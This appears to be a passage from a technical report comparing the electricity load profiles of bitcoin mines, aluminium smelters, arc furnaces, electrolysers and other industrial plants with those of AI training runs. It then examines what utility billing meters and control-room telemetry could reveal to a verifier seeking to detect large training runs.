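Some miners can earn more by shutting down and reselling their power than by mining. Majumder cites large Texas miners that reported contract power costs of about $30 per megawatt-hour, and Bisnow's *Texas Leaders Sour On Bitcoin Mining* reports that more sophisticated operators use ERCOT programmes to sell unused capacity back to the grid. In August 2023 the wholesale price reached about $4,000 per megawatt-hour. If a 100 MW mine could resell its contracted power at that price, it would take in $400,000 an hour, compared with about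 $6,000 from mining at a hashprice of $0.05.

Transmission charges give Texas miners a reason to switch off even when electricity is cheap. TheEnergyMag's *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) explains the four coincident peaks (4CP) method of setting these charges. ERCOT finds the 15 minutes of highest demand across its grid in each month from June to September. A large customer's average demand in those four intervals sets its share of transmission costs for the following year. The newsletter quotes an estimate of about $50,000 per MW per year for a customer running at full load in all four. Majumder and colleagues, using one utility's rates, calculated $29.76 million a year for a 500 MW mine, or nearly $60,000 per MW.

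Operators can't know which interval was the monthly peak until the month is over, so they shut down whenever one looks likely. The 2025 peaks fell at 5 pm on June 19, July 30 and August 18, and at 5:30 pm on September 4. Price is a weak signal of a peak, since power cost around $25 per megawatt-hour during that year's highest demand, about 84 GW.

For a 100 MW mine, missing one of the four peaks costs about $1.25 million. Suppose the mine pays $30 per megawatt-hour and hashprice is $0.05, so it keeps roughly $3,000 an hour after paying for power. Shutting down for four hours on all 22 weekdays of a month would lose it about $260,000, so stopping every afternoon would be worthwhile. At a hashprice of $0.15, the same 88 hours would lose it about $1.3 million, slightly more than it would save by avoiding the peak, so the operator would have to choose which days to shut down.

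Texas regulators may soon change this incentive. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Publication of Amendments* (2026) would replace the four summer peaks with twelve monthly ones and measure each over 30 minutes. Miners would then have a reason to shut down near each monthly peak, year-round. State law requires the commission to amend its transmission-cost rules by 31 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*.

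ERCOT also pays customers to stand ready to switch off, which is called demand response. In its largest reserve programme for such customers, relays cut the load automatically if the grid's frequency falls too low, or the customer cuts it within ten minutes of a request. *Modeling and Analysis of Utilizing Cryptocurrency Mining for Demand Flexibility* (2022) gives an average price of $11.27 per megawatt-hour of capacity held ready. At that price, which is several years old, a 100 MW mine selling its full capacity every hour would earn nearly $9.9 million a year. Because a mine must be running to offer this service, the payments encourage the operator to keep demand steady. When Texas ran short of power in February 2021, customers of all kinds in the programme cut more than 1,400 MW.

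### What curtailment looks like in the load profile

On a 15-minute or hourly record, a curtailment is a near-vertical drop, a low stretch that usually lasts a few hours, and a climb back to the previous level. Its timing and depth depend on the reason for it:

| Reason to cut | Likely time | Likely shape |
|---|---|---|
| Power costs more than mining earns | Any season, often early evening as solar output fades | Partial steps, with the least efficient machines going first |
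| Transmission charge | Late afternoon on the hottest days, June to September | Most of the site, for several hours |
| Paid reserve | During a shortage or a sudden frequency drop | The contracted amount, cut within ten minutes or automatically |

The best-known case of miners cutting their load came in August 2023, during record heat in Texas. Batcoinz's newsletter *The Bitcoin Adoption Forecast* says that Riot Platforms and other miners cut their power use by more than 95% at peak demand, powered down within seconds and were off for more than 120 hours over the month. A 100 MW mine doing the same would have dropped below 5 MW and been off for more than 16% of August. The newsletter promotes bitcoin mining, but such a fast drop is plausible for this type of equipment. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a non-profit association of grid engineers, reports that data centres, mines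 and other loads connected through power electronics can ramp up or down within seconds.

Even when a mine shuts down quickly, its power changes much more slowly than a training run's. A 100 MW mine that takes ten seconds to power down changes by 10 MW per second, compared with 600 MW per second during each transition of the training run in the worked example. However, the mine's total drop is larger and lasts for hours, so a slow meter records it easily.

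Majumder's estimates of the average response are smaller than the August 2023 case. Between noon and 7 pm, the mines drew about 9% less than they otherwise would have in the summer of 2021, and about 39% less in the summer of 2022. These percentages are hard to convert into megawatts. Some zones had hours with a recorded demand of zero, and Majumder added 0.0001 MW to every reading in order to take logarithms, which makes an hour at zero count as an enormous fall. A zone that normally draws 300 MW would show a 39% reduction if it drew nothing in one hour out of thirty and ran at full load in the rest. The study is good evidence that miners cut demand on summer afternoons, but weak evidence of the size of a typical cut.

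ERCOT's forecasters have to predict these drops to balance the grid. In *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, Butler (2025) reported that ERCOT had observed up to 3,700 MW of cryptocurrency load by February 2025. ERCOT uses machine-learning models, retrained every day, to predict the demand of large flexible loads in five-minute steps for the next two hours and in hourly steps for the next week. According to Butler, demand from June to September can fall dramatically from early afternoon as load operators avoid the peaks. In other months it usually varies little during the day but can drop sharply when supplies are tight and prices jump, mostly in the evening as solar output fades.

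The forecasters found that miners cut deeply on some summer days and only slightly on others, because operators make less effort on days that are unlikely to set the monthly peak. ERCOT therefore tries to forecast when the market expects a peak, which may not be when the peak occurs. It applies a separate curtailment curve to days that rank among the eleven with the highest demand in a window of recent, forecast and year-old data. Butler's slides still list high-error days as something to investigate. Majumder and colleagues also cite an ERCOT finding that mines facing the same conditions don't all respond alike. A verifier could therefore expect a mine to curtail on many of the hottest afternoons, but shouldn't treat one missed afternoon as suspicious.

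The 2026 season began in the same way. TheEnergyMag reports that on the first day of June's peak watch, ERCOT demand reached 81.3 GW and the mining services company Luxor told its customers to curtail for the first time that year. Demand came close to the same level at around 3 pm the next day, and Luxor told them to curtail again. Neither was certain to be June's peak, so a mine that followed both instructions would show a drop in load on two consecutive days, though the peak might fall on another day.

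Most other computing sites avoid this kind of interruption. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, notes that mines may give uptime less priority than traditional data centres do (white paper included in Eubanks's *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony* to Missouri's utility regulator, 2025). The most redundant data centres are available more than 99.995% of the time, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. A mine that shut down for 120 hours in one month had more downtime than such a data centre is allowed in 270 years.

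### Mines turning into AI data centres

Many of these mines may be converted to AI data centers. TheEnergyMag counted more than 5.1 GW of capacity that publicly listed North American bitcoin miners operated in Texas in the first quarter of 2026, and described mining revenue per unit of computing as near its record low. At a hashprice of $0.05 and the machine efficiency assumed above, a megawatt of mining earns about $520,000 a year before electricity costs. Riot's $9.1 billion lease at Rockdale comes to roughly $2.4 million per MW of computing capacity per year. This comparison overstates AI's advantage because Riot has to pay for a far more expensive building, but the gap explains why miners want to convert.

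Progress so far has been more in contracts and financing than in running chips. The two Rockdale leases total 216 MW of computing capacity, on a 700 MW connection. TheEnergyMag's June 2026 news list includes similar projects by other companies that have run mines. Hut 8 planned to raise $4.25 billion of debt for an AI data centre in Texas, Cipher Digital sought $810 million for its Stingray data centre, and Soluna formalised a joint venture for a 350 MW AI campus in Texas. These announcements show the companies' plans but not how many megawatts already serve AI.

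New data centres also fill slowly. Butler's figures put the highest observed demand from data centres already connected to ERCOT at 1,397 MW, about half of the 2,805 MW that ERCOT had approved. A mine converting to AI could therefore spend years with some halls mining, some running AI and others under construction.

Suppose a site has 80 MW of mining machines and 20 MW of AI accelerators doing a training run like the one in the worked example. The accelerators alternate between 20 and 14 MW and average 17.9 MW, so the site averages about 98 MW. This swing produces a spectral line at 0.9 Hz with an amplitude of 3.4 MW, while the mining machines add only about 26 kW of random variation if they vary independently. The mine makes the swing a smaller share of total demand but adds little noise to hide it. A verifier with a fast enough meter would have a much better chance of detecting training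 here than among thousands of megawatts of unrelated loads.

On a slow meter, the useful readings come from the hours of curtailment. If the operator cuts 95% of the mining load on a hot afternoon and the training continues, the site falls from 98 MW to about 22 MW, whereas an all-mining site would fall to 5 MW. The remaining load is a rough estimate of the non-mining load. As the conversion proceeds, the summer drops should shrink each year. If the AI tenant serves users instead of training, the remaining load might also rise and fall with users' daily activity.

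The estimate's obvious weakness is that the operator chooses what to switch off. It may keep its most efficient mining machines running, which would make the AI share look larger. An AI tenant might also cut its own load, which would make the share look smaller. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reports that regulators required one such data centre to curtail rapidly in grid emergencies. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining and Demand Response*, a blog from a company that serves miners, argues that a data centre running time-sensitive work can shed only part of its load, and not within seconds. If so, an operator has a reason to keep some mining machines beside the AI halls permanently, since it can switch them off when the grid operator requests cuts and keep the AI chips running.

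## How smelters, arc furnaces and other industrial plants draw power

Heavy industry has no typical load profile. An aluminium smelter's demand can stay level for months, an arc furnace's demand jumps erratically several times a second, and a rolling mill's demand rises with every pass of the steel. On a meter that samples slowly, the smelter is the hardest of these to tell from a training run. If the meter samples quickly, machines that repeat the same movement every second or so are the most likely to be mistaken for a training run.

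### Aluminium smelters

A smelter makes aluminium by electrolysis. It dissolves alumina, the oxide of aluminium, in a bath of molten salt at about 960°C and passes a direct current through the bath to separate out the metal. Each bath, called a cell or pot, needs only about 4 volts but hundreds of thousands of amperes, so smelters connect hundreds of cells in series and pass the same current through all of them. A line of 300 cells at 4.2 volts and 350,000 amperes draws 441 MW.

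Rectifiers, which convert the grid's alternating current to direct current, hold the current steady, so demand changes mainly when a cell's voltage does. The biggest routine change is the anode effect, which occurs when a cell runs short of alumina and a film of gas covers its positive electrode. The voltage jumps, perhaps to 30 volts, until the control system adds alumina and breaks the film. In the 441 MW example, one anode effect adds about 9 MW, or 2%. If each cell had one every ten days, the line would have about 30 a day at irregular times. They would appear as small bumps in an otherwise flat one-second record. They would barely show on an hourly meter, since 9 MW for three minutes adds only 0.45 MW to the hour's average.

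*Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a hypothetical smelter that makes 200,000 tons a year and averages about 300 MW. Its load has steep peaks and troughs as furnaces ignite, melt and idle, and it has little flexibility to change its demand for the grid. The report's own figures make these swings hard to believe. An average of 300 MW over a year is about 13 megawatt-hours per ton, roughly what electrolysis alone needs, which leaves hardly any of the load for furnaces that switch on and off. The description fits a plant that melts scrap much better.

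Records from Alcoa's Warrick smelter in Indiana also contradict it. Todd (2015), in slides for the US Department of Energy, puts the smelter's demand at 470 MW over 24 hours of traditional operation. He contrasts that with 31 May 2011, when Warrick put 70 MW, about 15% of its load, under direct control for the grid's benefit.

Smelters can vary their demand within limits because molten cells store heat. Without current, the bath cools and starts to solidify, and the industry usually estimates that cells can survive about three to five hours. In December 2016, a power failure of more than five hours at Alcoa's smelter in Portland, Australia, froze many of its cells. Restarting frozen cells can take months.

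A partial cut leaves most of the heating in place, so a smelter can make one far more often. By Alcoa's count, its Warrick smelter responded to conditions in the Midwest's electricity market more than 1,800 times in 2007, or about five times a day. The smelter also offered regulation, a service in which a customer or power station keeps adjusting its power to help balance the grid. Alkadi and Starkey (2013) report a range of 25 MW up and 25 MW down on a baseline of 500 MW. Alcoa and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2009) had already suggested that smelting might be ideal for this service.

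A smelter that provides regulation adjusts its power on the grid operator's instructions, and a fast meter records those changes. Todd lists regulation as a four-second service. If the smelter receives a new target every four seconds, the targets can't follow a rhythm faster than one cycle every eight seconds, or 0.125 Hz. That limit is well below a training cadence near 1 Hz, but the slower 0.045 Hz rhythm in Jensen and colleagues' training trace is within it. The smelter's adjustments should be irregular because they follow the grid's needs, so a long enough recording would probably distinguish them from training.

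Emergency cuts are bigger and faster. The Australian Aluminium Council (2026) says a smelter can shed large amounts of load in less than a minute. With an hour's notice, the smelter can put extra power into the pots beforehand and recover faster. Repeated interruptions within a short time are harder to manage. Governments and grid operators pay for this ability or are exploring it. Canary Media's *New Zealand has a surprising tool to boost its grid* reports that in 2021 the Australian government offered up to $14.8 million a year for four years to support one Alcoa smelter's participation in an emergency reserve scheme. It also describes pilot projects with smelters in Iceland. CleanTechnica's *Rio Tinto Enters Into Demand Response Agreement With Renewable Energy Suppliers* (2024) covers a similar deal in New Zealand. A grid that depends on hydropower can run short of power for months, and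 a smelter can help for that long only by taking whole groups of cells out of production.

A smelter's cells would freeze if its power dropped to nearly zero for eight hours. If a declared smelter's record shows such a drop and a return to full power the next morning, the site is probably something else. A bitcoin mine or a cluster of AI chips could produce that record. This check can't catch a site falsely declared as a smelter if it runs continuously, and it requires a meter on the smelter itself. Warrick, for example, had its own generators behind the grid connection, so a meter at that connection would have recorded demand minus the generators' output.

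### Electric arc furnaces

An electric arc furnace melts scrap steel with arcs, continuous electrical discharges between graphite electrodes and the metal. Each batch, called a heat, usually takes less than an hour. Melting 150 tons needs very roughly 60 megawatt-hours, so a furnace that does this with the power on for 40 minutes draws about 90 MW.

Over a day, the load profile shows blocks of high demand separated by gaps while the furnace is emptied and refilled. If the 90 MW furnace runs for 40 minutes and then stops for 10, a billing meter with a 15-minute window reads between 30 and 90 MW. Hourly readings stay between 60 and 75 MW because every hour includes at least one pause. The combined load of several furnaces on staggered schedules would be flatter still.

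Demand is erratic early in a heat, while the arcs burn down through loose scrap. Shifting scrap can short-circuit an arc or leave a gap that puts it out, so power can change by tens of megawatts in a fraction of a second. Motors or hydraulics move the electrodes to restore the arc, but they take longer than the disturbance did. Once the scrap has melted into a flat pool, the arcs become much steadier. The furnace also distorts the shape of the current, which a later section covers.

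These swings make the local voltage fluctuate, which makes nearby lamps flicker. People notice flicker most at about 9 Hz, but it can bother them from below 1 Hz up to about 25 Hz. The low end of this range overlaps with the 0.2 to 3 Hz band of Choukse and colleagues' training job. A detector that only measured fluctuation around 1 Hz could therefore misclassify a steelworks as a training run.

The shape of the spectrum separates them much better. Suppose a furnace's demand varies at random with a standard deviation of 10 MW, spread evenly between 0 and 10 Hz. Its variance is 100 MW², or 10 MW² per hertz. The 100 MW training run in the earlier worked example has a spectral line with an amplitude of 17 MW, and so a variance of 17²/2, or about 145 MW². With Ko and Zhu's 10% variation in iteration length, half of that variance falls in a band only 0.06 Hz wide, at a density of about 1,200 MW²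 per hertz. That is about 120 times the furnace's density, although the two loads' total variances are similar.

A real furnace's fluctuations are usually stronger at low frequencies, so assuming an even spread makes the training run look easier to detect than it would be. If all of the furnace's variance lay below 2 Hz, the line would still be about 24 times the background level. A smaller training run next to the furnace would be much harder to find, which makes a steelworks a better place to hide one than a bitcoin mine. The 3.4 MW line from the partly converted mine stood out clearly there, but beside this furnace it would be about five times the background level with the even spread, and about equal to it if all the variance were below 2 Hz.

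Some furnaces do have peaks in their spectra. According to the NERC white paper that Eubanks attached to her testimony, arc furnaces can produce sustained oscillations below the grid's 60 Hz as a natural by-product of the arc. The paper reproduces a study of how two proposed furnaces in Bangladesh would affect the shaft of a steam turbine. One furnace's oscillations matched a frequency at which the shaft naturally twists and produced lasting pulses of torque, while the other's didn't match and their effect mostly died away after an initial jolt. Turbine shafts usually twist at 10 Hz or more, well above a training cadence, but a peak in the spectrum still doesn't prove that a load is a computer.

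An arc furnace's power draw is predictable over a schedule of heats but erratic from second to second. *The Power Problem Behind AI*, by Benson and Surbella, calls a furnace's consumption "staggered and predictable" because its owner can warn the utility before switching it on and it then stays on for an expected period. Within that period, however, the draw fluctuates quickly enough to cause flicker, which utilities have worried about for decades. On a fast meter, an AI training run is more predictable than a furnace, because its dips come about one iteration apart.

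Steelmakers can cut their power use by delaying the next batch, which reduces output but doesn't damage the furnace. Stopping mid-batch is more wasteful because the steel cools and needs reheating.

### Rolling mills, hoists and compressors

Rolling mills and other cyclic machines look more like AI training because they draw power in regular pulses. Their loads differ from training loads in the steadiness of the rhythm and the size of the swings in megawatts.

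In a reversing rolling mill, a slab of hot steel passes back and forth between rollers that make it thinner and longer. The motors may draw 10 MW or more while steel is between the rollers and much less while the mill reverses. Each pulse of power lasts longer than the one before because the slab is longer. If the slab starts at 10 metres, grows by 25% with each pass and moves at 3 metres per second, the first pass lasts about 4 seconds and the seventh, about a minute later, lasts about 16. The pattern restarts with the next slab. The length of a training run's power cycle also drifts, but it doesn't change fourfold every minute.

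A mine hoist, which lifts ore up a shaft, repeats its cycle every one to three minutes, or at roughly 0.006 to 0.017 Hz. This is far below 1 Hz but closer to the 0.045 Hz dips in the training trace. The hoist's motor draws the most power while accelerating the load, less at constant speed, and may feed power back while braking. Large hoists draw several megawatts, and the cycle varies with shaft depth and how quickly the skips fill and empty.

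Reciprocating compressors, which squeeze gas with pistons, pulse much faster. A compressor turning at 300 revolutions per minute needs more power at some points in each turn than at others, which produces a ripple at 5 Hz and its multiples. Many run on synchronous motors, whose speed is an exact fraction of the grid frequency. Grid frequency normally stays within a few hundredths of a hertz of 60 Hz, so the 5 Hz line moves by only a few thousandths of a hertz. On Ko and Zhu's assumptions, a training line would be more than ten times wider. A line that is too sharp for training and follows the grid frequency probably comes from a motor. An operator could try to give a training run an equally exact rhythm, but would have little reason to unless it wanted to disguise the run as a compressor.

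The power draw of some smaller machines fluctuates at frequencies within the training band. Machines that weld steel mesh for reinforced concrete can make one or two strokes a second, each drawing a short burst of current. A large grinding mill in a cement works may turn about 15 times a minute, so any unevenness in its rotation shows up in its power draw at about 0.25 Hz.

The size of a line is a better guide than its frequency here. If a welding machine or compressor makes a line with an amplitude of 1 MW, a training run with the same proportions as the worked example needs only about 6 MW of accelerators, or some 8,400 Nvidia H100s, to match it. A verifier would have to distinguish smaller runs from ordinary machinery by the exact shape of the line. A run with 60 MW of accelerators would make a 10 MW line near 1 Hz, which few single machines could produce. A factory with many machines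 couldn't easily produce it either, because they would have to pulse in step.

### When a cycling load shakes the grid

A load that rises and falls at regular intervals can make the whole grid oscillate, which engineers call a forced oscillation. The effect is largest when the load's rhythm matches one of the grid's natural frequencies. Engineers have studied cyclic loads as a cause since at least 1966. The possible sources they list include steel plants, cement mills, aluminium processing plants and particle accelerators, whose magnets can take in and release power every few seconds.

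Size and frequency are better documented for oscillations that began in power stations. In January 2019, the output of a steam turbine in Florida swung by 200 MW at 0.25 Hz, according to the NERC white paper. This frequency is close to a natural frequency of the eastern North American grid, so the oscillation spread and reached as much as 50 MW in New England. It lasted 18 minutes, with no reported damage. In November 2005, a faulty steam valve at a plant in Alberta that supplied a petrochemical works made the plant's output swing by about 20 MW at roughly 0.25 Hz. Power flows between Oregon and California then swung by about 200 MW.

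These events show that an oscillation can be ten times larger far away than at its source, so a verifier who measures it on a distant line can infer little about the size of the load that caused it. An oscillation in the training band may also come from a generator, with no large customer involved.

It can be hard to tell whether a nearby factory is causing a disturbance on the grid. The North American Synchrophasor Initiative's *Observed Oscillations with New Wind Gen near Steel Mill* (2019) describes an oscillation in Nebraska that April. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) take many time-stamped grid readings a second, and only one of several in the area showed the oscillation in its voltage and frequency data. A large steel mill and new wind generation were both nearby, so location alone left at least two possible sources.

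NASPI now treats AI training as a potential source of forced oscillations. An arc furnace's power draw also fluctuates strongly at these frequencies, but usually too randomly to stay in step with the grid's own oscillations for long. A large training run's power draw fluctuates at nearly the same frequency for weeks, which makes it more dangerous to the grid and easier to recognise.

### Hydrogen electrolysers

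Electrolysers split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Like smelters, they run on direct current, but the common designs work at much lower temperatures and don't freeze when the power stops. *Large Loads*, an ESIG report by Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), puts most large projects at 10 to 100 MW. The cells account for 65 to 75% of demand, and most of the rest goes to compressing the hydrogen, cooling, converting power and purifying water.

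Operators usually keep demand nearly constant because starting and stopping wears the equipment, so the load can be as flat as a smelter's. A plant that must use renewable electricity may instead follow the wind or the daily rise and fall of solar output, and one that buys on the open market may follow prices. The same company can switch patterns when its contract changes.

How fast the plant can follow depends on its technology:

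- Proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers separate the gases with a solid membrane, and typically change their current by 1 to 20% per second. A 100 MW plant could change by 1 to 20 MW in a second.
- Alkaline electrolysers, the most mature type at large scale, use a liquid electrolyte and change by 0.5 to 2% per minute. At those rates, a 100 MW plant would need 50 minutes or more to go from zero to full power. They also can't run below about 5 to 25% of full power, because hydrogen and oxygen could mix and explode.

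The alkaline figure may be too pessimistic. Meier and colleagues also show a megawatt-scale alkaline plant in Germany following a changing power target from second to second, and small alkaline units responding to changes in grid frequency. Perhaps the slow rate describes routine operation at large plants, while the tests show what the equipment can do over a narrower range.

Operators have no reason to cycle either type once a second. A PEM plant could be programmed to do so, but even at 20 MW per second, a 100 MW plant could change its load by only about 11 MW in half of a 0.9 Hz cycle, compared with the 30 MW swing in the training example. Electrolysers are more likely to confuse a verifier who has only hourly data. A plant that draws constant power and cuts back when electricity is expensive could look very much like a bitcoin mine. The best clue is its slow return, since cold starts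 commonly take one to two hours and a mine can usually come back sooner.

### The loads side by side

Fitzmaurice and colleagues classify large loads as "slow" or "fast" and by whether they are flexible. A load is fast if its normal operation changes its demand by at least 50 MW within an hour, about 12 times a year or more. That threshold suits a grid operator planning its reserves, but it puts arc furnaces and training runs in the same category. It also classifies their example of a 150 MW bitcoin mine as slow, although a Texas mine that shuts down on 20 summer afternoons would easily qualify as fast.

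Their taxonomy is more useful on flexibility. It counts AI training as flexible because operators can queue or delay jobs, whereas Meier and colleagues call it only "potentially flexible". The more cautious label seems right as long as AI chips are so expensive that owners want to keep them busy all the time.

The NERC white paper includes a recording from a 50 MW block of a training site. As a run started, demand changed for about a quarter of a second at 1.9 times the reference load per second, or about 95 MW per second if the reference is the block's full 50 MW. At the same proportional rate, demand at a 100 MW site would change by 190 MW per second, less than a third of the rate in the worked example.

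| Load | Typical size | Shape | Periodicity | Ramp speed | Curtailability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelter | Hundreds of MW | Flat, with small bumps from anode effects | None near 1 Hz | Large cuts in under a minute | About 5 to 15% routinely; a full stop for only a few hours |
| Electric arc furnace | About 50 to 150 MW | Erratic during melting, off between heats | Heats of under an hour; usually no sharp line | Tens of MW in a fraction of a second | Good between heats, wasteful during one |
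| Rolling mill or mine hoist | Several MW to more than 10 MW | Separate pulses | Seconds to minutes, varying with the product or shaft | Within seconds | Possible by stopping production |
| Reciprocating compressor | Usually a few MW | Steady load with a ripple | Very exact, often several Hz | Within each turn | Depends on the plant it serves |
| PEM electrolyser | 10 to 100 MW | Flat, or following renewable output or prices | None, or daily | 1 to 20% per second | Good, down to zero |
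| Alkaline electrolyser | 10 to 100 MW | Flat, or following renewable output or prices | None, or daily | 0.5 to 2% per minute, faster in tests | Good down to 5 to 25%, then it must shut off |
| Bitcoin mine | Tens to hundreds of MW | Flat, with deep drops lasting hours | None expected near 1 Hz; drops cluster on hot afternoons | Seconds to minutes | Nearly the whole load |
| AI training run | Tens to hundreds of MW | Repeated dips, plus larger drops at checkpoints and stops | Often near 1 Hz, with slower rhythms possible | Roughly 200 to 600 MW per second for 100 MW of chips | Possible, but idle chips are costly |

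## What billing meters and utility records can show

Utilities already meter every large customer and keep the readings for years, so a verifier with access to their records could check a country's big loads without installing any equipment. Billing readings are much too infrequent to show a training run's cadence, but they show how a load varies over hours and seasons. This is enough to distinguish some kinds of load, but often not a training site from a bitcoin mine.

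### What a utility holds, and who can see it

A utility bills a large customer from readings of average active power over intervals of 5, 15 or 60 minutes. It usually also records the power factor, which is the active power divided by the product of voltage and current. The power factor falls below 1 when the current is out of phase with the voltage or has a distorted waveform, and the utility then needs larger equipment to deliver the same active power. At a power factor of 0.8, a 100 MW site needs equipment sized for 125 megavolt-amperes.

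Motors and arc furnaces tend to have low power factors, and a furnace's varies as the scrap melts. The power supplies in modern servers and mining machines bring theirs close to 1. A power factor near 1 can suggest that a site holds computers, but it can't show whether they are servers or mining machines. It doesn't rule out a furnace either, because steelworks install equipment that corrects the power factor before the current reaches the meter.

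Control rooms receive more frequent readings, typically every few seconds, so operators can balance supply and demand. *Grid Integration of Large Loads* (Matevosyan and Mai, 2026) notes that customers on the high-voltage transmission grid often have to send these readings. Most new large loads connect to that grid. Smaller sites connect to the local distribution grid, where the billing meter may be the only instrument.

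The utility also has the customer's own description of the planned site. A connection application typically gives the location, the maximum demand, the expected load profile and a schedule for how demand will grow as the site fills up. Matevosyan and Mai list other details that planners need, including the mix of electronic and motor loads, the backup supply and the site's response to voltage dips. The verifier could learn what the load is from an application listing 100 MW of AI chips, if the application were complete and true.

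Applications are often incomplete or out of date. Matevosyan and Mai report that developers treat demand profiles as proprietary and that utilities often receive incomplete or late information. Some developers file several applications for one project to find out which location can connect soonest. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of nine grid operators and finds that ERCOT already screens for such duplicates, while the operators in the mid-Atlantic United States and Tokyo are still planning or discussing it. A landlord who leases halls to several tenants may not control what they compute, and a site's use can change long after it connects, as happened at Rockdale.

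Few outsiders can see any of these records. The customer and the grid operator that settles the market can both see the customer's billing readings. Telemetry normally stays in control rooms, and applications normally stay with planners. A regulator can usually demand all three. Researchers mostly get totals, which is why the Texas mining studies used the combined demand of whole zones.

Police generally need legal authority to obtain utility records. A US federal appeals court held in 2018 that a city utility's collection of 15-minute household readings was a search under the Constitution, though a reasonable one. In 2025 a court in Sacramento ruled that the municipal utility had broken state law by telling police about homes whose high consumption suggested cannabis growing. Businesses have weaker privacy rights than households, so for data centres, legal objections may be less of an obstacle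 than the owners' wish to keep commercial information secret.

### Why averaging removes the cadence

Suppose a site's demand contains a smooth wave of amplitude A and frequency f, and the meter averages over a window of τ seconds. Complete cycles cancel, so only an unfinished one affects the reading. Integrating the wave over the window and dividing by τ gives

remaining amplitude = A · |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|

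The sine never exceeds 1, so the remainder is at most A/(πfτ). The 100 MW training run in the earlier worked example had a 17 MW wave at 0.9 Hz. With a 15-minute window, τ is 900 seconds and πfτ is about 2,545, so at most 7 kW remains. One server with eight H100s draws more than that once its share of cooling is included. A wave at exactly 0.9 Hz would average to zero, because it completes 810 whole cycles in the window.

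| Averaging window | Most that can remain of a 17 MW wave at 0.9 Hz |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1.5 MW |
| 1 minute | 100 kW |
| 5 minutes | 20 kW |
| 15 minutes | 7 kW |
| 60 minutes | 1.7 kW |

Random differences between iterations affect a 15-minute reading more than the regular cadence does. In Ko and Zhu's model, the power level of each phase varies by about 5% of peak, or 5 MW here. Averaged over 810 iterations, that variation still moves the reading by about 130 kW. But the resulting changes have no rhythm, and any load with some randomness would produce something similar.

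A longer record wouldn't recover the rhythm of a training run. It can help an analyst find a weak signal that repeats exactly, but training iterations vary too much. With the 10% variation in Ko and Zhu's model, the spectral line is about 0.06 Hz wide, roughly a hundred times the whole range of frequencies that 15-minute readings can represent, so any signal left after averaging would look like noise.

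Meter readings retain more of a slower rhythm, but too little to be useful. The trace that Jensen and colleagues rebuilt had dips about 22 seconds apart. If that rhythm also had an amplitude of 17 MW, up to 130 kW of it would remain in 15-minute readings and up to 400 kW in 5-minute readings. Both are less than half a percent of the load.

Averaging also affects whether a load complies with grid rules. Song and colleagues report that the grid operator in Alberta lets large loads change by at most 10 MW per minute, and that the Danish operator allows 60. The training run in the worked example drops by 30 MW in 50 milliseconds, about once a second. An operator that checked instantaneous power would find a breach in every iteration. If it compared one-minute averages, these swings could account for no more than about 200 kW of the difference between consecutive readings, and the run would pass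 easily.

### What a slow instantaneous reading shows

Some control-room instruments report the power at a single moment rather than an average. A reading every four seconds doesn't shrink the swing, but it misrepresents the timing. The swing appears at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. If the readings are T seconds apart, a wave of frequency f appears at

apparent frequency = |f − k/T|

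where k is the whole number closest to fT. With readings every four seconds, fT is 3.6 and k is 4, so a 0.9 Hz wave appears as a 17 MW wave at 0.1 Hz, with a cycle of ten seconds. With readings every ten seconds, it completes nine whole cycles between readings and appears constant. If the cadence then drifted to 0.91 Hz, a slow wave would appear with a cycle of 100 seconds.

An analyst can't recover the real frequency from one instrument's readings. A 0.1 Hz wave in four-second readings could come from a real frequency of 0.1, 0.15, 0.35, 0.4, 0.6, 0.65, 0.85 or 0.9 Hz, among others. A second instrument with a different reading interval would shorten the list. Variation in iteration length makes the real frequency even harder to identify because it spreads the false line over about half of the frequency range that four-second readings can represent.

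Widely spaced readings preserve the distribution of power levels better than their order. In the worked example, about 65% of instantaneous readings would be close to 100 MW and the rest close to 70 MW, however far apart the readings were. After a few hundred readings, a histogram would have two peaks. A bitcoin mine's would have one narrow peak, and an arc furnace's would be spread over a wide range. Two peaks wouldn't identify training with certainty, because a rolling mill also alternates between high and low power, and other loads on the site would blur the peaks.

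Whether a record shows the power swings from training also depends on how the data are measured and stored. Many instruments average readings over a second or so before reporting them, and a one-second average cuts the 0.9 Hz wave from 17 MW to about 1.9 MW. Control rooms may also store a new value only when it differs from the last one by more than a set amount. A verifier would need to know these settings before concluding that a site with steady telemetry was not training.

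### What remains over hours and seasons

The simplest measure from billing data is the load factor, the average demand divided by the highest reading. A smelter running normally has a load factor close to 100%. A 100 MW mine that dropped to 5 MW for 120 hours of a 744-hour month would have a load factor of about 85%. The 90 MW arc furnace that is off for 10 minutes in every 50 averages 72 MW, a load factor of 80% before counting maintenance.

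A training run's measured load factor depends on the interval over which the meter averages power. The worked example peaks at 100 MW and averages 89.5 MW, so its load factor is about 90% on instantaneous readings. On a 15-minute meter, the peak reading is also about 89.5 MW, so the load factor is nearly 100% for as long as the run continues. An uninterrupted training run therefore looks as steady as a smelter in ordinary billing records.

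The daily load pattern helps separate inference, which tends to follow its users' waking hours, from training and mining, which don't. The load's response to weather separates computing from smelting. Matevosyan and Mai reproduce International Energy Agency figures in which cooling and environmental controls take about 5 to 30% of a data centre's power. If a 100 MW site used 8 MW for cooling on a cold night and 16 MW on a hot afternoon, its 15-minute readings would rise and fall by 8 MW with the temperature. A smelter loses its heat to the air and has no comparable chillers. Mines also respond to weather, but in Texas the effect is small at night, and on summer afternoons their shutdowns hide it. The weather test cannot show what a data centre computes.

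Interruptions are a more promising sign of training. If chip power fell by 80% during a checkpoint, a 100 MW data centre's demand would drop by roughly 40 MW. A 30-second checkpoint would lower the 5-minute reading that contained it by 4 MW, and checkpoints every ten minutes would lower every second reading. On a 15-minute meter, the reductions would alternate between 1.3 MW and 2.7 MW, as windows contained one checkpoint and then two. Few other loads would alternate like that for weeks, although a factory machine on a ten-minute cycle could.

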